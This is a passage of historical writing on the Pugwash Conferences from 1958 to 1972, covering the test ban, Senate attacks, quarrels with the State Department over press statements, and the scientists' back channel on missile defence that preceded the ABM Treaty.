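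Norman Cousins, editor of the American magazine Saturday Review, played a larger part in that last stage than Pugwash did. He visited Khrushchev in December 1962 and again in April 1963, carrying messages to and from Kennedy. At the second meeting Khrushchev complained that he had persuaded his colleagues to accept three inspections, believing this would satisfy the Americans, and that Washington had then asked for eight. Cousins told Kennedy that Khrushchev was angry and urged the president to make a fresh start. On 10 June, in a speech at American University in Washington, Kennedy announced new talks in Moscow and said the United States would not be the first to resume atmospheric tests.

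Cousins was as much an advocate as anybody at Pugwash, having helped to found SANE, the best-known American campaign against nuclear testing. But Khrushchev knew that Cousins had Kennedy's approval, whereas he had to guess how much the signatures on the black-box paper were worth. Kennedy and Khrushchev were also writing to each other directly, their countries' diplomats had been negotiating since 1958, and both men had just been through the Cuban missile crisis, so it is difficult to argue that the treaty depended on Pugwash.

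Pugwash's contribution came earlier and is harder to isolate. At its meetings, Soviet and American scientists learned each other's arguments about testing, and one of those Americans then spent two and a half years advising Kennedy and pressing for a ban. Rubinson considers the period around the treaty the high point of the American group's influence during the Cold War. But its most concrete proposal concerned underground tests, which the treaty did not ban.

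The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September 1963, while the Pugwash scientists were meeting in Dubrovnik. Their press statement recommended that the three nuclear powers exchange all their records of explosions and earthquakes, and suggested an international seismological station with staff from several countries (Pugwash, 1963).

### The Senate staff analysis

In May 1961, four months after Wiesner entered the White House, the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee published *The Pugwash Conferences*, a 139-page "staff analysis" that became the standard case against Pugwash. The subcommittee's chairman was James Eastland of Mississippi, although Rubinson gives the title to Thomas Dodd. FAS named Eastland at the time, in wording that could also refer to the full Judiciary Committee, but The New Republic's account of the subcommittee's hearings on communism in the Caribbean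 had him presiding, with Dodd among the senators who assisted. Dodd ran Pauling's hearing and denounced the conferences as "communist conclaves", which may be how he came to be known as chairman.

The staff reached fifteen conclusions, which FAS reprinted. They wrote that supporters of communist causes had helped start the conferences and that Cyrus Eaton's money had made them possible. They argued that Moscow used the meetings to discredit American nuclear policy and sent experienced, disciplined representatives, while the Americans came "merely as individual scientists" with no clear idea of how communism operated. The staff also accused the Soviet delegates of trying to impose an international discipline on American scientists that would override their duty to their government.

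According to Rubinson, the evidence consisted only of favourable articles about Pugwash in left-wing publications such as the Daily Worker. This was a poor method, since communists could praise a conference without controlling it. Yet some of the conclusions were correct. The staff said that the Soviet Academy of Sciences chose its delegates under Party discipline, and the Soviet archives show that the Party leadership approved them. The archives also contain instructions to use the conferences for propaganda. A leading French communist, Frédéric Joliot-Curie, did help to start Pugwash, and Eaton did pay for the first conference.

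The staff erred mostly in how they interpreted these facts. They accused Bertrand Russell of setting a tone that weakened American scientists' will to resist Soviet aggression, although Russell had once wanted the West to threaten Moscow with war. Their claims about funding were out of date. In a 1960 letter about Eaton, which FAS printed, the American members had already explained that other donors gave most of the money for the 1958 conference in Austria. The staff also complained that the organisers kept the proceedings secret from the public but sent them to Khrushchev. Eaton had sent him one set, but by 1963 at the latest, Pugwash was sending its proceedings to heads of state in various countries.

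The archives also contain evidence against a smoothly run Soviet plan. Topchiev had to keep persuading his superiors that the meetings were worth attending, and he sent his superiors a paper by Leo Szilard that contradicted Soviet policy. The staff conceded that their charge of enforced unanimity might not apply to the Moscow conference.

The oddest mistake in the Senate analysis was to describe the Americans as innocents without official experience. Wiesner had reported to Eisenhower after Lac Beauport and to the State Department after Moscow, and by the time the analysis appeared he was advising Kennedy every day. A critic who knew this could have asked the much better question of whether Soviet scientists were using Wiesner to mislead the president.

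During hearings on the test ban in 1963, conservative senators on an Armed Services subcommittee revived the attack on Pugwash. They accused the Soviet scientists of "lying" to Wiesner in Moscow in 1960 and said the Soviets had been planning new tests all along. The Soviet Union had resumed testing in September 1961, which made the charge plausible. It does not prove that anybody lied, because Khrushchev could have changed the policy after a delegate described it accurately in December 1960. Still, Wiesner had based his report on conversations with people whom the Soviet government had selected and briefed, so it was reasonable to ask how he had checked what they told him.

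Most senators and witnesses at the treaty hearings assumed that the Soviets would cheat if they could. Secretary of State Dean Rusk did not try to change their minds, and told them that the treaty did not rest on trust. That argument was safer than appealing to the goodwill Wiesner had found in Moscow.

The analysis had done Pugwash little harm in the White House. Kennedy sent greetings to its conferences as president, and in 1962 Senator Jennings Randolph of West Virginia praised its call for full disarmament. But the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee's *Pugwash Conferences Revisited* (1964) covered events up to October 1964 and again discussed Soviet attempts to influence the conferences. By then the president was Lyndon Johnson, who had known Dodd in the Senate.

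## Private sessions, public statements and lost favour in Washington, 1958–1968

Senators attacked Pugwash for its origins and its Soviet guests, which the scientists could do little about. The State Department objected to the public statements that Pugwash issued after its conferences. The scientists could have stopped issuing them but kept doing so, and between 1964 and 1967 they lost much of the goodwill that Kennedy's administration had shown them.

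### From closed discussion to press statement

From 1961, working groups did most of the detailed work at the conferences. They usually had fifteen to twenty members, from both blocs and from non-aligned countries (Kraft 2020, *Confronting the German Problem*).

The Venice conference of April 1965 shows how private discussions became a public text. It opened on a Sunday morning with speeches by Italian politicians in front of the press. The 77 participants then split into five working groups, which met in private until Thursday, when they read their reports to everyone and heard comments. On Friday the groups revised the reports, and the Continuing Committee used them to write a statement for the press. According to the newsletter of Pugwash (1965), the committee also released the full reports of the three groups on scientific cooperation, which had found little to disagree about. It released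 only a summary from the two groups on disarmament.

Privacy allowed participants to try out ideas that their governments had not approved. At Dubrovnik in 1963, one participant suggested a way to get past the dispute over inspections under a test ban. Each country would be entitled to a minimum of perhaps three inspections a year. It could demand another by depositing a large sum, say $100 million, which it would lose if the demand proved unjustified. If a diplomat had proposed this, it would have seemed to be an official offer.

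Joseph Rotblat mentioned the scheme that October in a letter to the British magazine New Scientist, reprinted in Pugwash (1963). He was answering the columnist Geminus, who had called the Dubrovnik statement "a mixed blessing" at best. Geminus thought that professional institutes had overtaken the amateurs of Pugwash as a source of ideas on disarmament, and that Pugwash was now more valuable as an unofficial channel between East and West. Rotblat replied that the statements were "hardly a fair measure" of the conferences, because new ideas came up in the working groups, at meals or "during a swim in the sea". If so, Pugwash encouraged outsiders to underrate it by publishing the statements.

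The case for publicity was clearest in 1958. The Vienna Declaration, which grew out of eleven points Eugene Rabinowitch had drafted on the social responsibilities of scientists, became the closest thing Pugwash had to a creed. It said that mankind had to abolish all war, including local wars, and that scientists had a duty to explain the dangers of the nuclear age to the public. They could not do that in a private memorandum, so they held a public meeting in Vienna before an audience of nearly 10,000. Much of the declaration was also general enough for American participants to support without contradicting their president.

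Later statements made more specific proposals, which Pugwash hoped governments would take up. The Venice conference suggested that the United Nations proclaim an international year for the preparation of disarmament, and the proposal reached the British prime minister. When a member of Parliament asked about it in June 1965, he said the government was still studying it, according to Hansard (1965).

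Kraft notes that newspapers and radio in the East covered the conferences generously and favourably, while Western coverage was thinner and less friendly. Even a neutral statement would therefore have been more useful to Moscow than to Washington.

### The Europeans change the agenda

Until 1962 only American, Soviet and British scientists sat on the Continuing Committee. After the conferences in England that year, the West German group complained that scientists from the smaller European countries stood "am Rand" (at the edge) of discussions that the three big delegations dominated. Kraft traces how the Europeans changed this. Since 1959 ten to fifteen of them, at first all from Western Europe, had been meeting in Geneva about twice a year. They wanted Pugwash to discuss the division of Germany because it was the most likely cause of a war in Europe.

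In March 1963 Hans Tolhoek of the Netherlands and Karol Lapter of Poland gave this group a paper on a disarmament zone in Europe. Six months later a working group at Dubrovnik called for a Central Europe without nuclear weapons and criticised West Germany's reluctance to discuss one. The West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, considered such a zone incompatible with NATO's defence of Europe. In September 1964, at Karlovy Vary in Czechoslovakia, another group said it was urgent for West Germany and the former occupying powers to recognise Germany's existing borders.

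In Kraft's account, Dutch, Danish and West German scientists had their own reasons to want a settlement, which makes it hard to see these reports simply as Soviet texts that naive Westerners had signed. But American officials had reason to question whether the reports expressed the scientists' own opinions, because the most insistent Europeans came from Poland and Czechoslovakia, whose governments held the same views, and Moscow had a say in whom Czechoslovakia sent.

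The West German physicist Gerd Burkhardt and the East German physicist Max Steenbeck wrote a paper for Dubrovnik that avoided this difficulty. They wrote some passages jointly and gave their separate views in others. They agreed that hopes of reuniting Germany under one government in the foreseeable future were "illusory". Burkhardt defended much of his government's position but blamed it for encouraging hopes of recovering the land lost to Poland. Steenbeck called West German rearmament a national betrayal. Rotblat, who supervised the project, asked for the disagreements to be "clearly marked" so that nobody would read one side and miss the other. Readers in Bonn or Washington could tell exactly what each man had accepted, which was rarely true of a conference statement.

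### The multilateral force

The press release from Karlovy Vary reported that one working group unanimously opposed NATO's proposed multilateral force. FAS described the force in 1964 as a fleet of surface ships armed with thermonuclear Polaris missiles, with each crew drawn from several NATO countries. Its American supporters hoped that a share in nuclear defence would keep West Germany from wanting its own bomb. The Soviet Union protested that the plan would bring West Germany closer to control of nuclear weapons.

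Non-communists also opposed the force. In the July 1964 newsletter of Pugwash (1964), the British science journalist John Maddox wrote that the proposal to include West Germany was holding up talks in Geneva on stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, and he feared it would sour the rest of the negotiations too.

The White House had almost certainly refused to send the conference a greeting before anybody in Washington could have read the press release. Kennedy used to send greetings to Pugwash, and Lyndon Johnson sent one to the conference in India in January 1964. On 13 September 1964 Jerome Wiesner and Paul Doty cabled from Czechoslovakia to ask for another (US Embassy in Czechoslovakia, *Telegram Containing Message from the Pugwash Conference*, 1964). McGeorge Bundy, Johnson's national security adviser, answered that Pugwash would survive without the "banality" of a "repeated official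 blessing from on high". The Continuing Committee was still meeting on 19 and 20 September (Russell Archives, *BRACERS Record Detail for 117662*, 2010). A greeting was only worth sending while the conference lasted, so Bundy almost certainly refused before the committee had finished its statement.

A State Department official gave Bundy the real reason in a handwritten note, warning that the message might hurt Johnson in an election year "because of congressional criticisms of Pugwashery". Rubinson doubts the danger was serious, having found no remarks about Pugwash in the Congressional Record for 1963 or 1964. But the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee completed its second report on Pugwash that year, so the official had some cause for worry. Johnson was also unusually afraid of Senator Thomas Dodd, and said in 1965 that he would be "destroyed" if Dodd accused him of being weak towards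 communists.

Bernard Feld, who ran the American group, had sent the State Department the conference papers as usual. On 1 December Llewellyn Thompson, the former ambassador to Moscow who had advised Kennedy on the black boxes, replied with a complaint about the statement. He wrote that the conference was "a one-sided endorsement of Soviet policies" and made officials "extremely dubious about the usefulness of the entire exercise". Ten days later Herbert Scoville of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wrote that the Soviets could use such statements as propaganda.

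Rubinson describes how Feld's colleagues reacted to the letters. Bentley Glass denied that the Russians had skilfully perverted American opinion, and thought officials were overestimating domestic support for the force. Franklin Long, a Cornell chemist who had held Scoville's job until the previous year, conceded that the text was "rather hard on the American position" but did not consider this serious. Alvin Weinberg, who directed the government's Oak Ridge laboratory, was more worried. He remembered a conference at which the Russians had "insisted on their wording". He told Feld that Pugwash was most useful as a sounding board for ideas the State Department was discussing but had not yet adopted, and that losing the department's interest would be very unfortunate.

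Feld privately called Thompson's criticism unfair and close to paranoid. In his official reply on 31 December, he wrote that Thompson should stop seeing Pugwash mainly as part of a "propaganda duel". If the Soviets gained some small advantage, he argued, it was "a small price to pay" for conversations with some of the most influential scientists in Eastern Europe.

Feld was probably right about the exchange as a whole, but his answer to Thompson was a poor one. The State Department had to deal with the propaganda that came with conversations the scientists enjoyed, and Feld did not explain why those conversations required a press release. Events favoured the scientists on the force itself, as Johnson stopped pressing the allies to accept it that same December and it was never built.

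### The test at Venice

In February 1965 the British Foreign Office learned that the State Department kept its officials away from Pugwash so that it could more easily "disown the conclusions" of a bad meeting, but it "discreetly" briefed the American participants. The department had also considered cutting off funds if the anti-Western statements continued. In March Rotblat warned Feld that the Russians would want a statement on Vietnam at the next conference, as sustained American bombing of the North had just begun. He did not mind one himself, but he asked whether it would do too much damage in the United States. He also wanted Wiesner to get a greeting from Johnson, because people would interpret a second failure to send one as a withdrawal of official support.

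Feld went to Venice believing that many people in Washington regarded the conference as "a test". He told Rabinowitch afterwards that he had taken "much more of the 'establishment' attitude" than usual. He thought the Soviets should consider the trouble Americans faced when they got home, although he acknowledged that the statements caused problems for Soviet scientists too.

The result was mixed. On Vietnam, the statement said that participants disagreed about the war's origins and how to end it, and that each national group would report the different opinions to its government. Pugwash admitted in its newsletter that this passage was non-committal "for obvious reasons" and hardly did justice to the discussion, which had included specific proposals for a settlement. The passage was hard to fault as brokering, because it acknowledged the disagreement publicly and left the substance to be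 reported to officials in private.

Other passages were less careful. The statement repeated the Karlovy Vary conclusions on the multilateral force. It called for a halt to underground tests until a treaty banned them, which resembled the condition Kennedy had refused in 1962. Most members of one group wanted all foreign military bases closed as soon as possible. The statement also criticised the United States by name for using riot-control gas in South Vietnam. It argued that once an army used any gas, there was no clear point at which it would stop escalating to deadlier ones, and that armies would use supposedly mild gases on civilians in situations where they would never have used a more destructive weapon.

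The argument about gas was good and did not depend on anyone's view of the war, but the statement never criticised the Soviet Union by name. Thompson complained about this on 23 April. He warned Feld that the government would probably not look on future meetings "with sympathy" unless Pugwash balanced its statements or stopped issuing them.

In practice each text needed the consent of Soviet participants, who could not sign criticism of their own government, so even a fair discussion without any Soviet trickery was likely to produce a lopsided statement. Feld could do little about this by taking a harder line, since only 11 of the 77 people at Venice were American.

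The next conference, held in Addis Ababa around New Year 1966, was the first devoted mainly to the problems of developing countries, according to Pugwash (1966). The British embassy in Washington had reported in 1963 that American officials wanted Pugwash to move to this subject, but Johnson still sent no greeting. Feld wrote to the State Department that a message would have been "highly appropriate" for such an uncontroversial conference.

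### Russell, Muller and Kohler

By 1967 Bertrand Russell had become a new embarrassment for the Americans. He had drifted away from Pugwash, which Rabinowitch thought "much too tame" for him. In 1960 he had founded the Committee of 100, which used civil disobedience against nuclear weapons, and by the mid-1960s he was denouncing the Vietnam War and organising a mock trial of Johnson. In March 1967 the MIT biophysicist Alexander Rich warned Feld that Russell's "extremely adverse publicity" was reflecting badly on Pugwash. Rich feared it would become harder to get letters of recommendation from prominent people, including several senators. The scientists could hardly disown the man who had launched the Manifesto, and they had no control over what he said.

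They did have some control over their own meetings. After the conference at Ronneby, Sweden, that September, the Cornell political scientist Steven Muller wrote a frank assessment, quoted by Rubinson, warning that Pugwash would lose its value "to everybody" if it came to be known only as a communist front. He blamed this risk on the Soviet habit of using the conferences for propaganda. He suggested discussing the problem openly with the Soviets before the next conference, so that polemics could be confined to one plenary session and the working groups could discuss prepared papers.

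Muller's plan would have protected the most productive conversations and given Soviet delegates a place to give the speeches their superiors expected. It would have done less to protect the press statement. At Venice the working groups had revised their reports after hearing comments in plenary sessions, and a plenary session had ordered the passage on gas. Confining the speeches to such a session might therefore have given them more influence over the statement. Rubinson found no sign that anyone adopted the plan.

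That December, Foy Kohler, a senior State Department official who had recently been ambassador in Moscow, made a simpler proposal. He asked Rabinowitch to stop issuing conference statements, which he called "this ancillary propaganda exercise". He had found the Continuing Committee's statement from Ronneby "one-sided". He understood that the American participants regarded such texts as "bacon" for the Soviet delegates to take home, but he told Rabinowitch that the statements lowered the standing of the conferences and kept Pugwash from getting the recognition that many scientists thought it deserved.

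Kohler's letter was friendlier than Thompson's, and it identified a real trade. Soviet delegates had to justify each trip to the Party, and a favourable statement made that easier. Without such statements, Moscow might have sent fewer or less important delegates. Nobody tested this, because Pugwash kept issuing them.

### The fear of CIA money

In February 1967 the New York Times reported that the CIA had for years secretly funded student, academic, labour and other organisations through front foundations. Many Pugwash scientists wondered whether their own group had received CIA money.

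Feld assured Rabinowitch and Long that it was not. He wrote that the front foundations were among the many that had turned the group down a few years earlier, and joked that the CIA must have thought Pugwash "either too unreliable or too ineffectual for support". Rich was also relieved, and recalled that they had once rejected a participant who was reportedly living entirely on CIA money.

Rabinowitch was less certain. He remembered that the group might have received $3,500 from the Kaplan Fund, but perhaps before the CIA began channelling money through it. His recollection is weak evidence of CIA support, because the sum was small and he was unsure of the dates, but Feld's blanket denial was too confident. Linus Pauling claimed that Pugwash had taken $100,000 from the agency in 1961, but Rubinson found no evidence for this.

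Some of the pressure came from within the American scientific establishment. Rabinowitch told Feld that Frederick Seitz and Harrison Brown, leading members of the National Academy of Sciences, wanted "some influence on the political behavior" of the American participants. Rabinowitch did not expect the Academy to succeed in keeping out leftists or fierce opponents of the war. Feld noticed that the State Department's support was inconsistent, and worried that this would matter more as the group came to depend on the department's goodwill for money. He welcomed the department's suggestions but said he would be "vastly disturbed" if it tried to use Pugwash as a front.

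In March Feld told Rotblat that the Americans were keeping their list of participants "clean" after a "narrow escape from CIA infiltration". The suspicion was still present in 1968, when Jeremy Stone, an American arms control specialist, felt obliged to assure Feld that he had never worked for the CIA.

Rubinson contrasts this alarm with how lightly the same people took accusations of communism. In 1966 Long passed on a rumour, based on a poster for a meeting, that communists had taken over Pugwash in Italy. Feld went through the names, found one person who was "certainly a Communist", a Polish intellectual, and concluded that the source of the rumour was biased.

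The difference makes sense given whose trust was at stake. Americans who looked like Soviet dupes lost favour in Washington, where support for them was already weakening. If they had looked like CIA agents, they would have lost the Soviet and European scientists, without whom there would have been no conferences. The charge about money was also easier to deal with, because Feld could check it against his accounts but had no similar way to prove that a statement was balanced. And the money charge was front-page news in 1967, when the communist charge was ten years old.

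### Why Washington lost interest

Rubinson concludes that the American group was willing to give up influence in Washington to keep its independence. Thompson and Scoville had implied that Pugwash would find more favour there if the Americans restrained their Soviet colleagues. If the Americans had done so, they would have confirmed the European suspicion that Washington controlled them. The group never took an official position on this, so Rubinson infers its choice from its behaviour.

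Feld and his colleagues probably did not knowingly sacrifice favour in Washington for their independence. Feld tried to satisfy the State Department at Venice, but failed because the Americans could not dictate the text. Rubinson's own evidence also suggests that the leaders often neglected the problem because they did not take it seriously. They did value their independence, which helps explain why they did not threaten to walk out over the statements.

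It is also unclear how much influence Pugwash still had in the White House to lose. Johnson had already refused to send greetings to the Karlovy Vary conference when its statement appeared, and he ignored the Addis Ababa conference although its subject was harmless, so the wording of the statements cannot have been his main reason. Rubinson offers several others, including that Johnson thought scientists should help with domestic programmes and resented their advice on nuclear weapons and foreign policy. The President's Science Advisory Committee lost ground along with Pugwash, although it had never issued statements with Soviet academicians. The committee remained somewhat useful by helping with weapons, and a 1968 list of its accomplishments had more entries under military technology than under any other heading.

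The Vietnam War further damaged the scientists' standing in Washington, because many of those who wanted arms control were also trying to stop the war, which Johnson wanted to win. In 1968 Doty, one of the Americans whom officials trusted most, ended an argument about the spread of nuclear weapons with the advice, "End the Vietnam War. Get out of Czechoslovakia." The advice was aimed at both superpowers, but that would not have helped much with Johnson. That September the Nice conference called complete American withdrawal from Vietnam a "necessary condition" of peace.

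Meanwhile the two governments were talking to each other more. They had a test ban treaty and were negotiating another on the spread of nuclear weapons, so officials had less need of physicists to find out what Moscow thought. Feld said in 1981 that Pugwash had "seemed less and less interesting" during détente, the easing of tension between the superpowers, because the two sides had many other ways to talk. Geminus had already pointed to a similar problem in 1963, the growing number of professional institutes.

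Public statements did matter at the State Department. Thompson, Scoville and Kohler all complained about them specifically, and Weinberg, who was not hostile to Pugwash, believed the department's interest was worth keeping. If Pugwash had published less, it would probably have kept more friends there but gained little from Johnson. Officials still used individual participants. In the summer of 1967, between Thompson's complaints and Kohler's, the administration sent messages to Hanoi through a French scientist from Pugwash.

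The American physicist Richard Garwin, a regular participant, wrote that October that the conferences had "accomplished almost nothing". He conceded that they had educated people, "some of whom are very important", and wondered why an organisation that needed only a few thousand dollars was "so unloved" in the United States.

### The quieter Amaldi Conferences

Scientists later tried a format with less publicity. The Amaldi Conferences, which began in the late 1980s, are named after Edoardo Amaldi, an Italian physicist who had attended the Venice conference. Like Pugwash, they deal mostly with arms control. *Political problems facing governments in using scientific advice* (Gottstein and Matz, 2007) explains that their participants are delegates of national academies and scientific societies, whereas people attend Pugwash as individuals. The conferences mainly aim to keep scientists well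 enough informed to challenge government experts in parliamentary hearings and the press. They therefore put less emphasis on public statements, though their proceedings go to interested ministries and parliamentary committees, at least in Germany.

Gottstein and Matz think scientific advisers should generally set out a government's options, with the risks, costs and benefits of each, and leave the choice to politicians. They note that politicians can easily dismiss a bare recommendation, especially if the opposition has already adopted it. The call at Karlovy Vary to recognise Germany's borders was a recommendation of this kind. Burkhardt and Steenbeck's paper was closer to what Gottstein and Matz want, since it set out two positions and showed where they overlapped.

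Comparing Pugwash with the Amaldi Conferences doesn't show whether Pugwash should have kept quiet in the 1960s, because the Amaldi Conferences started as the Cold War was ending, when no superpower was fighting a war that their participants wanted to condemn. Issuing fewer statements also didn't guarantee the Amaldi Conferences an audience in government. Foreign ministry officials and members of parliamentary committees have taken part in only a few cases, and Gottstein and Matz say the organisers still need to do more to get their expertise to decision-makers.

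## Back channels on missile defence and Vietnam, 1960–1972

In December 1967, Foy Kohler asked Pugwash to stop issuing conference statements and advised a group of American scientists on what to discuss in Moscow. The scientists belonged to the Soviet-American Disarmament Study Group (SADS), a smaller forum that issued no statements and may have influenced a treaty. Earlier that year, another private channel, also begun at a Pugwash meeting, had carried an American offer to North Vietnam, but the channel failed within four months.

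### From Szilard's proposal to SADS

Leo Szilard had proposed private talks, and the first took place after the Moscow conference of 1960, but turning them into a series took more than three years. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *RG XXI-B*, a guide to the group's papers, lists Richard Leghorn as the first chairman, in 1961, and Donald Brennan as the second. Paul Doty took over in 1963 and got money from the Ford Foundation, while Mikhail Millionshchikov secured the Soviet Academy's cooperation. In June 1964 the two sides met off the record for two weeks in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

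Unlike a full Pugwash conference, SADS had only two delegations and no press statement to agree on. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *U.S.-Soviet Discussions*, a confidential record of the Moscow meeting of 28–30 December 1967, lists seven Americans and ten Soviets, plus a row of Soviets who sat at the back and said nothing. Millionshchikov asked everyone not to release anything to the press. At the end, he agreed that the bilateral format had been far more productive than larger meetings.

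The channel was also fragile. After meetings in 1964 and 1965, more than two years passed before the next bilateral session on missiles. According to a CIA report attached to the National Security Council's *Soviets Invite US Scientists to Arms Control Meeting* (1967), Millionshchikov tried to arrange one in late 1966 but could not get clearance, which he blamed on the fighting in Vietnam. When permission came, the KGB interpreter Vladimir Pavlichenko told the Americans it was "from the top". Millionshchikov feared that China would use the meeting for propaganda, so Pugwash was to pay for it instead of the Soviet Academy.

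The CIA marked this information as unevaluated and withheld its source. But the report describes Millionshchikov's letters to the Americans in some detail, so somebody who knew of them was talking to the agency. Earlier that year, Bernard Feld had congratulated his colleagues on their escape from the CIA. Secrecy protected SADS from the complaints that Pugwash statements attracted in Washington, but it would have made such a disclosure more embarrassing.

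### How a defence can speed up an arms race

An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system uses radar to track incoming warheads and interceptor missiles to destroy them. The Soviet Union was already building one around Moscow in 1964. The American scientists argued that such a defence could make both countries build more bombs, although most people thought it was obviously safer than a bomb.

Suppose two countries each have 200 single-warhead missiles, and each believes it can deter an attack if 100 of its warheads would reach the other side in retaliation. A surprise attack might destroy half of a country's missiles, leaving just the 100 it needs.

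Now suppose one country builds 60 interceptors, each able to stop one warhead. If a first strike leaves its rival with 100 missiles, only 40 warheads will get through. To be sure of landing 100 again, the rival needs 160 surviving missiles, so it must start with 320 if the strike destroys half of them. If it suspects that there are 120 interceptors, or soon will be, it needs 440. The interceptors might work badly and stop only a few warheads, but the rival's military planners won't count on that. The first country then sees a rival with more than twice as many missiles as before, and has a reason to build more of its own.

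The rival could instead put three warheads on each of its 200 missiles. After losing half the missiles it would still have 300 warheads, and 240 would get past the 60 interceptors. Adding warheads is cheaper than building new missiles. But the other country would then face 600 warheads, three for every missile it owns, and may conclude that the rival is planning to strike first.

The defence also helps a country that strikes first more than one that is struck first. Sixty interceptors stop less than a third of a full salvo of 200 missiles, but they stop three-fifths of what a country can fire back after being hit. A government with interceptors might therefore be more tempted to attack first in a crisis.

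Defences were also a particular problem for disarmament because they mattered more against small arsenals. In 1967 the United States had about 2,200 missiles and bombers, against which 60 interceptors would hardly have mattered. Jerome Wiesner wanted both countries to cut their arsenals to one or two hundred missiles, which the Soviets called a "minimum umbrella". He told the Moscow meeting that a defence would be extremely unsettling at that level. If there were no missiles, a defence might be useful again as insurance against a few that somebody had hidden.

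Doty and the engineer Jack Ruina made the general argument in Moscow, and the defence analyst George Rathjens supplied the example. Asked whether Soviet defences had really caused the Americans to develop multiple warheads, Rathjens said yes. American officials had recommended this answer three weeks earlier. *Notes from Washington Meeting* (1967), written by one of the scientists, records their advice that the group could "properly say" multiple warheads were a response to uncertainty about Soviet defences. Doty had given the Soviets some warning by telling them at the start that his group's views on the nuclear balance were close to the administration's.

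Anatoly Blagonravov, a Soviet rocket specialist, was not convinced. He accepted that defences might affect the number of missiles, but thought engineers would keep improving accuracy and destructive power with or without them. Both countries kept adding multiple warheads for years after they agreed to limit defences, which supports his view. A defence gives the other side a reason to build more weapons, as the Americans argued, but the other side will not necessarily stop building if there is no defence.

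The air force's own plan for countering Soviet interceptors was to bomb them. According to Unredacted's *Declassified SAC History Indicates Massive Nuclear Strikes Planned Against Soviet Anti-Missile Sites* (2017), American war plans opened with massive attacks on the defence sites. Moscow's missile defences therefore gave American planners more targets.

### The Soviet answer, 1964–1967

American scientists argued against missile defence with Soviet colleagues in 1964, first at the January Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, and then at SADS. The Americans said that such systems would fail against a determined opponent, according to the physicist Frank von Hippel in *Arms Control Physics*.

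Millionshchikov heard Ruina call for a ban on defensive systems in 1964. Three years later he said that the Soviet side had not even thought the proposal worth analysing. They took it for granted that nobody could ban defences without dealing with offensive missiles too. He added that, with the destruction of the Second World War so fresh in people's memories, it was a proposal "we could not put to our own public let alone to ourselves". In October 1964 General Nikolai Talensky defended missile defences in a Moscow journal as a purely protective measure. Evangelista and colleagues note that the Soviet participants did not at first accept the American premise that each side should stay vulnerable so that neither would attack.

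US officials were making the same argument as the scientists. On 16 January 1964 William Foster, the head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, suggested over lunch with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that both countries give up large ABM systems, which he thought would cost at least $15–20 billion, according to Dobrynin's memoirs, quoted in PIR Center's *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* (2024). The Soviet Foreign Ministry therefore heard the idea from an official source in the same month as the Udaipur conference. In June 1967 Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, proposed it to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, and Kosygin rejected it. In September McNamara announced that the United States would build a limited ABM system to defend against China.

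That decision made the December meeting awkward for the Americans, who had to argue against missile defence three months after their government had chosen to build it. Wiesner reminded the Soviets that he and Ruina had opposed it at home too. Ruina said that Soviet policy had made it hard for American opponents to win. Most of the Americans' questions were about how to keep such systems "thin" enough not to threaten the other side's deterrent.

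The Soviets doubted the distinction between thin and thick missile defences, and Lev Artsimovich said they did not make it. Alexander Shchukin, a radio engineer, thought that a defence too weak to affect the balance would be a "cobweb" that could not stop a missile attack. He still considered defences moral to build, and repeated the Soviet case for them at length.

Positions had still changed, though the Americans had moved furthest. Wiesner had brought a memorandum listing four possibilities, one of which was to limit offensive missiles and defences together. The historian Vladimir Khvostov said this was the one to work on. Millionshchikov was "very satisfied" that the Americans no longer wanted to discuss defences alone. In return he accepted that keeping defences thin was a proper subject for study, though in 1964 he had not thought the subject worth analysing. The two sides drew up a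 list of further questions, beginning with whether they could find acceptable limits on ABM systems.

Millionshchikov was not ready to take it to his government. He said that if he recommended these questions to a leader, the leader would examine him like a student, and he did not yet know the answers. According to a preliminary CIA comment from that autumn, some Soviet scientists had also said that the main opposition to such talks came from the military, which had easier access to Kosygin than they did.

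### From the Moscow meeting to the treaty

The officials who met the American group on 5 December had above all wanted Moscow to agree to official talks, and Kohler repeated this. He also advised the scientists not to borrow an interpreter from the embassy, and to avoid the word "freeze" because it had acquired a bad reputation. When they offered to deliver American seismic data to the Soviets, he objected because he thought the data should go through official channels first. He was willing to use the scientists to sound out the Soviets, but not to replace diplomats.

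In Moscow, Doty and Wiesner pressed for talks between the governments, but it is hard to say whether this made any difference. According to the State Department's Office of the Historian, Soviet leaders delayed talks by linking them to settlements in Vietnam and the Middle East. They were about to announce the talks in August 1968 when Warsaw Pact troops invaded Czechoslovakia. In February 1969, Feld suggested that the next Pugwash conference discuss a freeze on both offensive and defensive missiles (*Proposals for Sochi agenda*, 1969). SADS met in Moscow on 30 October 1969, right after that conference, and official negotiations opened in Helsinki less than three weeks later.

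On 26 May 1972 President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and an interim agreement that froze the number of missile launchers for five years. The treaty allowed each country two defence sites with no more than 100 interceptors each. The two countries reduced the limit to one site each in 1974.

The result was close to the option that Khvostov had picked out of Wiesner's memorandum. The Soviets got an agreement on offensive missiles alongside the one on defences, and the Americans got defences thin enough to leave both countries vulnerable. Each country would check the other's compliance with its own satellites and other instruments, a method Wiesner and Rathjens had discussed in 1967. Wiesner had also pointed out the main weakness, which was that counting launchers, the only method he thought practical, would treat a missile with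 one warhead and a missile with several as equal.

At least two participants in the 1967 discussions later worked on the official agreement. Shchukin joined the Soviet delegation to the arms talks, and Henry Kissinger became Nixon's national security adviser. This overlap in people is better evidence of a connection than the resemblance between the texts, because American officials already held most of the same ideas and had briefed the scientists on them.

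Other causes certainly contributed. The American missile defence system was expensive and unpopular, and the Senate nearly stopped it in 1969. Unredacted argues that a powerful motive for Moscow to enter the talks was its wish to avoid a race in defences, which would have worsened the race in missiles. American scientists had made the same argument, but Soviet leaders could have reached that conclusion themselves by watching the Americans build interceptors and multiple warheads. In 1971, Kissinger and Dobrynin broke a deadlock in the talks through a private channel that involved no physicists.

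### Marcovich, Aubrac and the message to Hanoi

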